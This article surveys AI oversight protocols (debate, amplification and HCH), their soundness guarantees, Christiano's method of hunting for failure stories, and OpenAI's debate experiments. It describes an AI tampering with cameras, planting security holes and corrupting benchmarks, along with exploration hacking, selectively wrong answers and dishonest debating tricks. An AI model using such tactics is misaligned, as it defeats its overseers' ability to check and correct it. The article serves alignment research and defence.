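# Worst-case counterexamples to debate and amplification protocols

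## Debate, amplification and what a good protocol must guarantee

Debate and amplification are methods for supervising an AI system whose work a person cannot check directly. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, who decides which of them earns the reward. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones for AI assistants, and a model then learns to imitate the result. Researchers at OpenAI published papers on both in 2018. Each is an oversight protocol, a set of rules by which a weaker judge, with help from AI systems, rewards or rejects the answers of a stronger AI system. In much of the theoretical work since then, a researcher finds a case, however contrived, in which a dishonest system wins or an honest one loses, and then a researcher, often the same one, changes the rules.

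Such protocols are needed because training an AI system requires a signal that separates good behaviour from bad. A program can supply that signal for a game of Go, and a person can supply it for labelling pictures. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes other tasks, such as setting economic policy and designing a transit system, as "beyond human scale". No single person can take in enough of such a problem to judge a proposed solution, and waiting ten years to see how a transit system performs yields very little data. Developers then tend to reward a stand-in such as reported user satisfaction, and a system that pursues the stand-in hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. This problem is usually called scalable oversight. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security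 Institute, defines it as the problem of correctly rewarding the intended behaviour even when people cannot efficiently judge it.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a simple game in which two debaters see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum. The debaters can be two copies of the same model, which improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. After training, the model can state its answer without a debate. A separate model can learn to predict human verdicts, so people need to judge only a fraction of the games.

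Their example is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer to the judge, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate has narrowed from the merits of every place on earth to passport processing times, which the judge can look up. It ends when a debater sees no statement left that would change the judge's mind and resigns, not when the judge feels sure, since the judge may have felt sure after hearing Bali and again after the passport objection. Debaters also cannot change their answers. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she concedes that Bali beat her first answer, and she loses.

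The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In their own small test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, while the debaters saw the whole image, named the digit they would argue for, and took turns revealing pixels. A search algorithm played both sides. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels, but when the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of games. The game had few rules, yet dropping the requirement that the liar name a digit in advance lowered the honest side's share to 74.4%, which erased about half of the improvement over random pixels.

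### Amplification and the tree of questions

Amplification uses the same kind of help without the contest. Christiano and colleagues start with a person, H, and a model, X, that at first answers at random. H receives a question, asks X a fixed number of subquestions, reading each reply before asking the next, and then composes an answer. X is trained to predict the answers H produces with its help. At first H does all the work and X learns only the simple answers. Once X can give those reliably, H can use them to build slightly harder answers, X learns these in turn, and the process repeats. To save H's time, another model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines replies.

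"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" tested the scheme on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The program had to supply between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of solved examples. These results are encouraging about the training loop, but as the paper acknowledges, they are not evidence that people can break up the messy questions they would want the method for.

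If the process worked perfectly and went on forever, X would behave like a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this ideal HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described it to Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, with the same holiday question. One copy of you looks up flight prices, another compares climates and another reads the travel restrictions, and you choose a destination from their reports. No one could assemble that many people, so amplification approximates the tree one layer at a time, by training a model to imitate a small team and then training the next model to imitate a team made up of copies of the first.

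Debate relies on a similar tree but does not visit all of it. In Barnes's account, one debater has the whole tree of supporting claims in mind, and the other searches it for a flawed leaf, a claim at the bottom with nothing beneath it. The judge sees only the path to the leaf that the opponent picked. If every question splits into ten, there are a million leaves six levels down, and a debate examines one of them. If that leaf holds up, the judge has a reason to trust the other 999,999, because an opponent with every incentive to find a flawed one failed to do so. This inference depends on how well the opponent can find flaws, so a single transcript between weak debaters proves little.

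The protocols also differ in who asks and who answers. In amplification, the person (or a model of the person) has to think of the subquestions, and an independent copy of the model with no stake in the conclusion answers each one. In debate, the answers come from a debater trying to win, which is a drawback, but the challenges come from its rival. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage for debate when good subquestions are too hard for people to find. For example, a judge who can compare two destinations at a time can choose the best holiday after two moves, because Alice names a destination and Bob needs to name only one that is better. An amplification tree for the same choice must grow deeper as the list of destinations grows.

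### Completeness and soundness

An example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what a good debate protocol should guarantee. One system writes a large software change and a second criticizes it. The second system claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes one call to a library, and the disagreement comes down to which version of the library is installed. A person can check that without reading the rest of the code.

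The judge could still reject correct code or accept broken code. Completeness limits the first error and soundness the second. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines both for a debate in which A argues that a claim is true and B argues that it is false. The protocol has completeness c if, for every true claim, the judge accepts with probability at least c when A plays the honest strategy, whatever B does. It has soundness s if, for every false claim, the judge accepts with probability at most s when B plays the honest strategy, whatever A does. The definition requires c to be above one half and s below it. Running the debate several times and taking the majority verdict pushes the two numbers further apart. If nothing in the protocol is random, c is 1 and s is 0.

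Either guarantee is trivial to achieve alone. A judge who rejects every claim is never fooled, so s is 0, but c is also 0 and the protocol is useless. A judge who accepts every claim has perfect completeness and no soundness, and one who tosses a coin scores one half on both. Having both guarantees matters even more because the verdicts serve as rewards. An unsound protocol rewards a system for being convincingly wrong. An incomplete protocol wastes good answers, and if an honest player loses with a true claim, training also steers the player towards whatever does win.

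Both definitions concern what the best strategies can achieve, but training may not find those strategies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) therefore count a protocol as successful only if the first debater answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies at which training could settle.

### How far a limited judge can reach

Researchers use complexity theory to ask how much a protocol adds to a judge's abilities. The theory sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows with the length n of the question. A problem is usually considered feasible if that growth is polynomial, such as n³. For a question 100 symbols long, n³ is a million, while the exponential 2ⁿ has 31 digits. Each class of problems in the table contains the classes above it.

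| Class | Yes-or-no problems in it |
|---|---|
| P | A machine can solve them in polynomial time |
| NP | A "yes" has a proof of polynomial length that a machine can check in polynomial time, like a completed sudoku grid |
| MA | As NP, but the checker may use chance and need only be right with probability above two thirds |
| PSPACE | A machine can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
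| EXP | A machine can solve them in exponential time |
| NEXP | A "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check |

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time procedure H and ask which problems each form of supervision can settle. If H answers a question q unaided, it can settle the problems in P. If one system offers a solution x and H checks it, they can settle the problems in NP, where the answer is yes when H(q, x) accepts for some x. If two systems, Alice and Bob, debate, the answer is yes when Alice has a move x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every reply y by Bob. Each further round adds another "there is a move" or "for every reply". When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems that optimal play settles are exactly those in PSPACE. The proof is short because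 it relies on a textbook theorem that any PSPACE problem can be written as such an alternating game.

Counting primes illustrates the mechanism. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are 6. She must say how many lie in each half, and she claims 4 from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. Bob knows that the upper half has only 2, so he challenges that count. Alice splits her 3 into 1 from 9 to 12 and 2 from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the second group, and she splits it into 1 from 13 to 14 and 1 from 15 to 16. Bob challenges the last pair. Alice must now name the prime and says 15, but the judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5. The judge has only had to do a few additions and test one number. For a count over the numbers up to 2ⁿ, the dispute takes about n halvings. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

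Amplification can solve problems at least as hard as debate can. Irving and colleagues matched it to PSPACE as well, assuming that the tree of questions is only polynomially deep. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a post from 2020, removes that limit. To find out what a cell of a computer's memory holds at step i, a person in the tree asks about a few cells at step i − 1, and the copies who receive those questions do the same for the step before. The tree may be exponentially deep, but each question stays short because even an enormous step number takes few digits to write. Amplification can therefore solve every problem in EXP, at least in the idealised tree.

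By a 1992 theorem, a single all-powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true PSPACE statement. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that a second debater is still needed because the theorem covers only tasks with an exact mathematical definition. It fails once the computation may consult an oracle, a black box that answers one question in one step and whose inner workings nobody can inspect, but two competing provers can still make verification work. Human judgement is such a box, since no one can write down the procedure by which a person decides that a contract clause is fair. In this literature an oracle query therefore stands for putting one question to a person, and the number of queries measures how much human supervision a protocol needs.

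The judge may need to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that a judge must read. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out the result of every elementary step of a computation, and Bob gives the address of one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the address and three more bits: the step's two inputs and its output. For a computation of about a million steps, that makes 23 bits. They prove that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of n is enough for every problem in PSPACE, and for a slightly larger class. The transcript may be very long, but they count only the bits the judge reads.

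How much of this carries over to people is uncertain. Polynomial time is a loose model of human ability, since a person cannot sort a trillion numbers even though sorting is in P. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and acknowledge two idealisations in particular, a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power. The second is easy to miss in the prime example, where Bob must know the true count in every range that Alice names. This is trivial for 16 numbers, but no real system could do it for 2ⁿ numbers with n in the hundreds. The theorem's guarantee that an honest debater can win therefore doesn't cover a debater with limited computing power, who may know that an argument is false and still be unable to find the error.

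## How the search for worst-case counterexamples works

Paul Christiano, a co-author of both 2018 papers, rules out a protocol if he can find one plausible way for it to fail, such as an honest debater being unable to find an error. He explained this standard in *My research methodology*, a 2021 essay. He wants to prevent what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether most training methods prevent this depends on facts that nobody yet knows, such as what large neural networks learn and how they generalise, so Christiano looks for a method that works however those facts turn out. He alternates between proposing a training method and trying to tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. A method also fails if it is uncompetitive, meaning so costly or so limited that developers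 would prefer an unsafe alternative.

### The camera example

In Christiano's first example, an AI system has cameras and controls motors. Developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of motor actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. To act, the system searches for the plan whose predicted video would earn the highest rating.

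The failure story assumes that the predictive model captures more about the world than the raters understand. Some plans would then gain influence in ways that the model can predict but that no rater could notice in a video. That influence makes it possible to tamper with the cameras so that they record a pleasant fiction. The fiction can look better than any future the system could really bring about, so the search picks a plan that includes the tampering. This can happen even if nobody built a deceptive system, because the search only has to find the plan with the highest rating.

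It is hard to give an example of a plan that no human could understand, so one reader of the essay replaced the human raters with goblins and gave the AI system human intelligence. The goblins want furniture assembled, and they lose track of any object that leaves their sight. The system learns to switch off the cameras and drag in furniture from the office next door. The goblins conclude that the system can make furniture by magic, and they reward it.

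Christiano thinks such tampering is fairly likely to happen eventually, though it is far from certain and might take a long time. He rejects the method anyway, because nothing in the story contradicts what he knows about the world. To test the story further, he adds detail. The system might change configuration files, opening a security hole that people can't recognise, and then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Or, if its task is to design a computing cluster, it might corrupt the benchmarks people use to measure the cluster's performance. If he could not fill in such details without a contradiction, he would have to withdraw the story.

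This counterexample withstands scrutiny, so the next method has to address it. An obvious fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they would otherwise miss, as amplification and debate do. Christiano then gives a counterexample to those methods too, involving knowledge that no assistant can put into an argument. He proposes another method in response, and gives a counterexample to that as well.

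### When the search gets stuck

Christiano keeps several methods and several failure stories in mind at once. If he has no story against a family of methods, he looks for one that would apply to the whole family. If he can't find one, he specifies the method in more detail, because a concrete method is easier to attack. If a fully precise method still has no known failure, he thinks people should build it and see how it performs. He thinks it more likely that every method on his list will seem to fail, in which case he studies the failure stories to see what a new method would have to handle.

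When no new method comes to mind, he goes back to the stories and looks for contradictions. One of his own stories required a computer to simulate the physical world in detail, including itself, which is impossible, but a more complicated version avoided the contradiction and caused the same problem. If a story conflicts with a belief about the world that he is willing to rely on, he states the belief as an explicit assumption and drops every story that violates it. One example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that people with well-behaved AI systems can copy any strategy by which a misaligned system could gain influence. If some stories remain, he tries to combine them into a general account of why the problem may have no solution. He would count this as a second kind of success, because it could show which further facts about the world any working method would need.

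A counterexample can lead to a changed rule, an added assumption or an impossibility argument. A changed rule alters what the players may do, for example by banning them from switching answers. An added assumption keeps the rules the same but narrows the claim about the game, so researchers still have to check whether the assumption holds in real debates. An impossibility argument gives researchers a reason to stop patching a protocol and try another kind. For example, the limits of a single prover are a reason to add a second debater.

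### The same loop in program synthesis

Another reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that his goal has a familiar logical form: there is a protocol such that, for every plausible world, the protocol is safe in that world. Statements that combine "there is" with "for every" are hard to settle directly, because the searcher has to look through all the protocols and check each one against all the worlds. Programmers have the same difficulty when they want a computer to write a program that is correct on every input. They often use a technique called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, traces its main ideas to a paper he and four colleagues published in 2006. The computer keeps a list of test inputs and repeats three steps:

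1. Propose a program that gives the right result on every input in the list.
2. Search for any input on which this program is wrong.
3. If there is none, stop. Otherwise add the input to the list and return to step 1.

The first search looks for a program that passes a short list of tests, and the second looks for an input on which that program fails, so neither search has to handle "there is" and "for every" together. Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers, and the computer first proposes returning the first number. This fails on 2 and 5, so that pair is added to the list. Returning the second number works for 2 and 5 but fails on 7 and 3, so that pair is added too. The next proposal must be right on both pairs, which rules out adding the two numbers, since that gives 7 for the first pair. A program that compares the numbers and returns the larger one passes both tests and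 is correct on every other input.

As Solar-Lezama explains, each counterexample rules out every program that would fail on the same input, including programs the computer has not yet proposed. Christiano's camera story similarly rules out any method that selects plans only by how their predicted videos look to unaided people, whatever kind of model makes the predictions. The stories accumulate, and each new method has to work in all of them.

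*Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) examines whether better-chosen counterexamples would make CEGIS more powerful. One variant always returns the smallest counterexample under some fixed ordering, and it can find the same range of programs as standard CEGIS. Because the result concerns programs, it only mildly supports Christiano's habit of working with the simplest cases he can think of.

CEGIS can also run forever. In Solar-Lezama's example, the computer must find a constant c such that x never equals y + c for any x and y. No such constant exists, but for any finite list of pairs there is a constant that works. If the computer proposes 0, the checker returns the pair x = 3, y = 3. If it proposes 1, the checker returns 4 and 3, and if it proposes 2, the checker returns 5 and 3. Each proposal works on all the earlier counterexamples, yet the computer is no closer to an answer. Solar-Lezama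 observes that the technique works best when a faulty program fails on many inputs, whereas here a faulty constant works on most of them. A series of repaired debate protocols could follow the same pattern, with each repair removing only the latest counterexample. Researchers could not tell from the repairs alone that this was happening, so they need general arguments about what is impossible.

CEGIS also differs in that its checker can establish that no bad input exists, while a researcher can report only that nobody has thought of a failure yet. When a reader raised this point, Christiano replied that the difference would not matter until someone had a method with no known failure story, which seemed a long way off. Researchers would then switch from looking for failure stories to looking for an argument that none is possible.

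### From attack stories to definitions in cryptography

Computer scientists who study worst cases can usually write them down exactly, for example as a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. Nobody can write down a whole world this way, and Christiano admits that traditional theorists therefore have a clearer idea of what counts as a hard case. As a precedent, he cites the early years of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret and only gradually arrived at formal definitions.

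One such story concerns a protocol for playing poker without physical cards. Each card is a number x, and a player encrypts it by replacing it with the remainder when xᵉ is divided by n, for some fixed e and n. Lecture notes from Purdue University (2005) explain how this leaks information. Some numbers, called quadratic residues, are remainders of perfect squares divided by n, and encryption turns residues into residues and non-residues into non-residues. With n = 7 and e = 5, for example, the residues are 1, 2 and 4, and encryption swaps 2 with 4 and 3 with 5. If most of the high cards happen to be residues, Bob can deal himself high cards and Alice low ones without decrypting anything.

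The players could repair this protocol by using only residues as cards, but another leak might remain. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, proposed a scheme in which an adversary who knows the encryption method and sees the encrypted text cannot feasibly compute any information about the original. Cryptographers now call this property semantic security. It rules out the poker attack and every other attack that extracts partial information from the encrypted text. Completeness and soundness have the same role for debate, since they replace a list of known tricks with a condition on every strategy the opponent might use.

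Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, asked Christiano why the comparison had not made him more pessimistic, as it had Dai. Christiano replied that when practical systems fail, theorists could usually have described the attack in advance, and that people seldom care enough about security to act on such warnings. He added that he might become more pessimistic if someone took him through real cases in which careful analyses had gone wrong in subtle and surprising ways. *Another look at security definitions* gives Dai some support. It reviews definitions for digital signatures, encryption and resistance to leaks, finds surprising uncertainty about which ones are right, and concludes that even elegant definitions miss many types of attack. A soundness proof for debate could have the same weakness if its definitions leave out something a dishonest debater can do.

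### Reasons to demand success in the worst case

Christiano concedes that there may be no method that meets such a high standard. He adopts it partly because it makes research easier. Thinking of one way a method could fail takes less time than working out how the method will behave in practice. Researchers can spend much of their time on simple, extreme cases, since a method that works in every case must work in those. A method that has held up against a wide range of failure stories is also more likely to work on future AI systems whose design nobody can predict.

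In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris, who worked with Christiano on the 2018 amplification paper, distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst. One applies when an adversary is at work. Suppose ten clever people check the actions that a misaligned AI system proposes. The system will probably find a harmful action that all ten overlook, even if such actions are very rare. Shlegeris contrasts this with the process of training a model, which does not search for dangerous models, so the risk depends on how common they are. If half of the models that training might produce are safe, the chance of getting a safe one is about half.

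Debate training rewards a debater for winning, so it pushes the debater towards any argument that fools the judge, however rare such arguments are. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute raises a similar concern about results from learning theory, which typically guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε for some small ε. If ε is one in a thousand, a system that answers a million questions may get a thousand wrong. The standard theory treats these errors as randomly distributed, but a sufficiently capable system might choose which thousand questions to get wrong.

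Shlegeris also describes a reason to assume the worst even when there is no actual adversary. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although they know that usually nobody is listening. A method that keeps messages private under this assumption also works in easier conditions, but the converse is not true. The reply to a critic who calls a case far-fetched depends on the reason for assuming the worst. If the reason is an adversary, the critic must show that nothing selects for such cases or that the adversary could not find one. A researcher who assumes the worst for generality can agree that the case is unlikely and still try to solve it, as long as the assumption hasn't made the problem impossible.

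### Objections to the method

Many of the failure stories involve AI systems that nobody expects to see, such as a neural network that learns to simulate low-level physics or deduce theorems from axioms. Christiano replies that real systems will be messier but will still take steps that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling. He doubts that a method which fails for simple thinking would work for complex thinking, though he finds the reverse plausible. A larger, messier model is more likely to have a given desirable property in some part, but less likely to have it in every part. One reader worried more that solutions would work in toy cases but not in practice. Christiano's answer is to solve the simple cases first, then the harder ones. Simple counterexamples are therefore good evidence against a method, but surviving them is much weaker evidence in its favour.

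Christiano's standard also depends on the word "plausible", which he does not define precisely. Another reader remarked that a loose definition would require him to rule out everything logically and physically possible, while a strict one would have him studying typical cases after all. Christiano answered that no firm line is needed, because researchers can keep removing the most plausible remaining failure until only obviously absurd ones are left. However, a vague standard allows stories that apply to almost any method. One commenter offered such a story against every competitive method that uses AI helpers to supervise other AI systems. Any helper capable enough to be useful might also be complex enough to be dangerous, and people would then need another helper to check it.

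Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, liked the general approach but asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough to make him look for a new method. Shah recalled that critics of amplification had raised awkward cases early on, such as translating between two languages with the help of people who know only one of them. He thought Christiano's later argument against amplification mostly stated the same objection more clearly, and wondered what had changed. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it is not, and that amplification had probably always had failure stories. He also saw no sharp boundary between making a big change to a method and creating a new method.

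Shah was not fully satisfied. It seemed to him that he could object to any method on the grounds that nobody can completely control what a model learns or how it will behave in new circumstances. Christiano wanted a more specific story, covering the kind of model that training produced, why that model did well in training, and how it went on to cause harm. He adds such details until he finds a contradiction or becomes fairly convinced that someone could fill in the rest. He can never fill in everything, so at some point he stops and uses his judgement. Shah agreed that this was reasonable but did not think he could reproduce Christiano's judgements.

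The problem is less serious for formal debate protocols. A counterexample to soundness consists of a false claim and a dishonest strategy that wins too often against the honest one. Other researchers can check it without agreeing on what is plausible, but they still need judgement to decide whether the model of the human judge is realistic and whether the players have a believable amount of computing power.

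Another objection is that work on paper may miss what experiments would reveal. Christiano largely accepts this. He does not expect a literal proof of safety, and he thinks practical work will eventually take far more effort than theory even if the theory succeeds. For example, an argument on paper might show that the safe version of a method is less efficient than the unsafe version by some bounded factor, but only experiments can show whether that factor is 1.01 or 101. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work matters. He therefore wants people to do both kinds of work at the same time. Aaronson, a complexity theorist who has worked on alignment, makes a case for theory in *Theory and AI Alignment*. He describes recent progress in the field as almost entirely empirical. The fear, he writes, is that ideas supported only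 by experiments will stop working when people face a superintelligent system.

Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method against which nobody can tell a plausible failure story. Such a method could still fail in a way nobody had thought of. He attributed the estimate largely to "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One of these comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where researchers surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. He acknowledged that the alignment problem is stated imprecisely, which is a reason to expect less success, and he listed feasibility among his biggest concerns about the approach.

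### Questions for complexity theorists

In August 2025, researchers could apply for funding to work on several of these problems. The Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million led by UK AISI, included computational complexity among its research areas. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation, also listed complexity theory in a call for alignment proposals that month. In describing the area, UK AISI calls every existing debate protocol insufficient in some way and asks for improvements. It wants to know when such protocols have desirable equilibria, when they are provably impossible, and how large their errors can be.

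Some of UK AISI's problems call for new rules. For example, it asks for a protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking, in which a player withholds its best answers during training so that training never reinforces them. Other problems concern the limits of a protocol. In prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, one player breaks a claim into parts and the other assigns a probability to each part. The existing proof that a suitable second player exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. UK AISI suspects that this is unavoidable and invites theorists to "prove the claim, or find a counterexample". It also asks for practically important problems on which a limited verifier provably cannot guarantee safety when it relies on a more powerful, untrusted system.

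UK AISI also asks about the assumptions in existing proofs. Some proofs need several independent pieces of evidence for a claim, so that one mistake does not invalidate the whole argument. An AI system could supply many pieces that look independent but come from the same source, and a judge who counted them separately would become too confident. Human judges make this worse because they tend to share the same biases. Theorists can work out what kind of independence a proof needs, but it takes empirical work to find out whether evidence in engineering or scientific research has it. The institute asks for ways to test this topic by topic.

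## Ambiguous claims and the cross-examination rule

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI began looking for counterexamples to debate by having people try to win debates dishonestly. Two people who understood a physics problem argued about it in front of a judge who did not, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. When the wrong answer won, the researchers worked out which trick had worked, changed the rules to stop it and played again. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first six months of this work. By December 2020 the team had listed seven failures with a repair for each, and one that no rule change had removed.

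The expert players stood in for an AI system that knows more than its supervisors. If a company pays a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, the physicist has little reason to get them right. A developer who rewards an AI system this way has the same problem. Rules that reward a human expert for honesty might also work in AI training.

### Physics questions and lay judges

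In the earliest version, debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, read the transcripts and picked a winner. The team meant to compare these judges with people who had seen only the question, and with people who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges. Even smart, motivated people who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer, which suggested that the problem was the game itself. The team stopped collecting statistics and mostly played among themselves and with contractors. Their target was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, within ten minutes.

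Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same because the floating cube displaces its own weight in water and, since the air weighs almost nothing, melts into that same weight of water. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often get wrong and that no single argument settles. They dropped one about slinkies because they knew from videos what a slinky does but couldn't explain why. They dropped others after noticing, while building a case for the wrong answer, that the wording allowed a reasonable case for it.

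Barnes and Christiano write in *Debate update* that they later screened judges recruited online. A candidate had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The second condition excluded people who might have solved the problem without the debate. To stop the debaters from disputing what a question meant, the team also appointed a "question-definer", who knew about as much physics as a judge and ruled on the wording without seeing the debate or the answer. In August 2020 Barnes published a call for outside volunteers to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. OpenAI offered the honest debaters $30 an hour. Judges had five minutes to read the final round. If the volunteers found no hole in the rules, the team expected to recruit more of them or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

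Neither write-up gives a measured win rate, and the 90% figure was only a goal. Barnes told Filan (2021) that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what she had been doing. The evidence is a set of tricks that worked in play and arguments that a new rule stops them. The tricks count against the earlier rules, since an AI system could find any trick that a person can. Barnes did not expect anyone to provide strong assurance that the later rules succeed. She did hope for arguments that a rule excludes a whole class of strategies, which would be better than reporting that some people had tried to break it and failed.

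### Evasion and misleading arguments

At first, dishonest debaters won by avoiding questions. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than others. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "density varying" meant, and added a new question about another part of the problem. The judge lost track of which points the debaters had answered. In many of these debates, both debaters ended up repeating their best argument in slightly different words.

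When two physicists each tell a layperson that the other has made a mistake, the layperson can't tell which alleged mistake to look into, however carefully they read. Barnes and colleagues therefore set rules for choosing which dispute to examine. Both debaters simultaneously state two to four supporting claims, in no more than 250 characters altogether, and then write objections to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the only subject of the next round, so a debater can't switch to a stronger part of the argument. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Moving simultaneously also stops the dishonest debater from going first and breaking the problem down in a misleading way, which had left the honest debater merely attacking someone else's framework.

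These rules make the verdict depend heavily on what the judge assumes about everything outside the last round. The team told judges to assume that at least one debater is completely honest, so any claim both accept must be true. They were less sure what a judge should infer from a conceded objection. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising even a poor objection if it has a better chance than that. The team also worried that a judge who rewards only perfect honesty gives no credit for lying less, so a model in training might never learn to play honestly.

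The structured format let a dishonest debater defend a false conclusion with true claims. Suppose the debater argues that the water level falls when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts, because part of the bubble takes up room below the waterline and the air escapes when the ice melts. Both reasons are true, but the conclusion is false because the cube floats higher than a solid cube of the same size and displaces only as much water as its ice weighs. The honest debater has to challenge one of the claims, and neither is wrong. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer the round's claims support when taken together. The honest debater can choose that question and argue about the implication directly.

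Sometimes it is unclear what would make a claim true. "The king of France is bald" is the usual example, since France has no king. The team stopped asking judges whether a claim was true and instead asked which of two answers to a question was better. A cautious answer can then beat a confident one if the cautious debater shows that the confidence is unjustified. Judges can also consider why someone is asking. Filan suggested himself as an example. He is an Australian citizen who lives in the United States, so "yes" is an accurate answer to "Is Daniel an Australian?" but a poor one for someone who wants to know where he lives.

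The drawback is that "better" brings in the judge's values. Barnes mentioned American competitive debating, where a team may argue that the judges have a moral duty to vote for it, whatever the facts. She doubted that banning such appeals was desirable, even if possible, because a ban would also exclude questions about what a person should do.

### Paying to choose the next claim

The protocol still needed a way to choose which claim to examine next, and a judge could only guess. When the team let a randomly chosen debater decide, a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever they were chosen, so the debate would never reach a claim simple enough for the judge to assess. Barnes considered a forced draw as bad as a dishonest win, because a protocol whose debates always end in draws is useless for training.

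The repair was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to pick the next claim. At the end of each round, both say whether they are willing to do so. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater picks, and if both are, one of them is chosen at random to pick. Suppose a debater loses 1 point for each pick and gains 20 for exposing a false claim. An honest debater who needs five picks to reach the error ends up 15 points ahead. A dishonest debater who makes five picks against a sound argument finds no error and ends up 5 points down, so debaters no longer gain by stalling.

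The judge can now rely on the debaters to know where the mistakes are, even if the judge does not. This works only when the honest debater knows, but Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument whose error neither side can locate.

### Scoring uncertain claims

Debaters are often unsure, so they need to be able to state probabilities. But a rule that simply picks the better answer as the winner rewards exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. Whenever the claim turns out to be true, the higher number looks better, so the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A model trained to win as often as possible would learn to overstate its confidence.

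Barnes and Christiano's remedy was a proper scoring rule, under which people get the best average score by stating the probability they actually believe. One such rule gives each debater the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what turned out to be true. All the scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Debater's stated probability | Score if the claim is true (98% of cases) | Score if the claim is false (2% of cases) | Average score |
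|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

The exaggerator gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. Offsetting one false claim would take about 264 true ones, but true claims outnumber false ones by only 49 to 1. On average, the honest debater scores 0.086 higher, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts. This affects behaviour only if developers train debaters to maximise their expected score rather than their chance of winning.

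Separate probabilities can still misrepresent what a debater believes. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that A and B are both true and together refute the honest answer. The honest debater is confident in that answer for other reasons, so believes A and B can't both be true, but doesn't know which is false. If the honest debater gives each a probability of 50%, anyone who multiplies the two will conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true, although the honest debater puts that chance at zero. Under the revised rule, debaters answer each question assuming that whoever wrote it answered their own earlier questions correctly. The honest debater can then give A a probability of 50%, and B a probability of 0% if A is true.

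### What "between" means

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To support the claim, the debater says there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges either count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5 for the first or 5 and 7 for the second. If the opponent instead objects that the counts don't add up to five primes because both include 5, the debater replies that "between 5 and 10" obviously means above 5. All three challenges fail, although no single meaning of "between" makes the whole argument sound.

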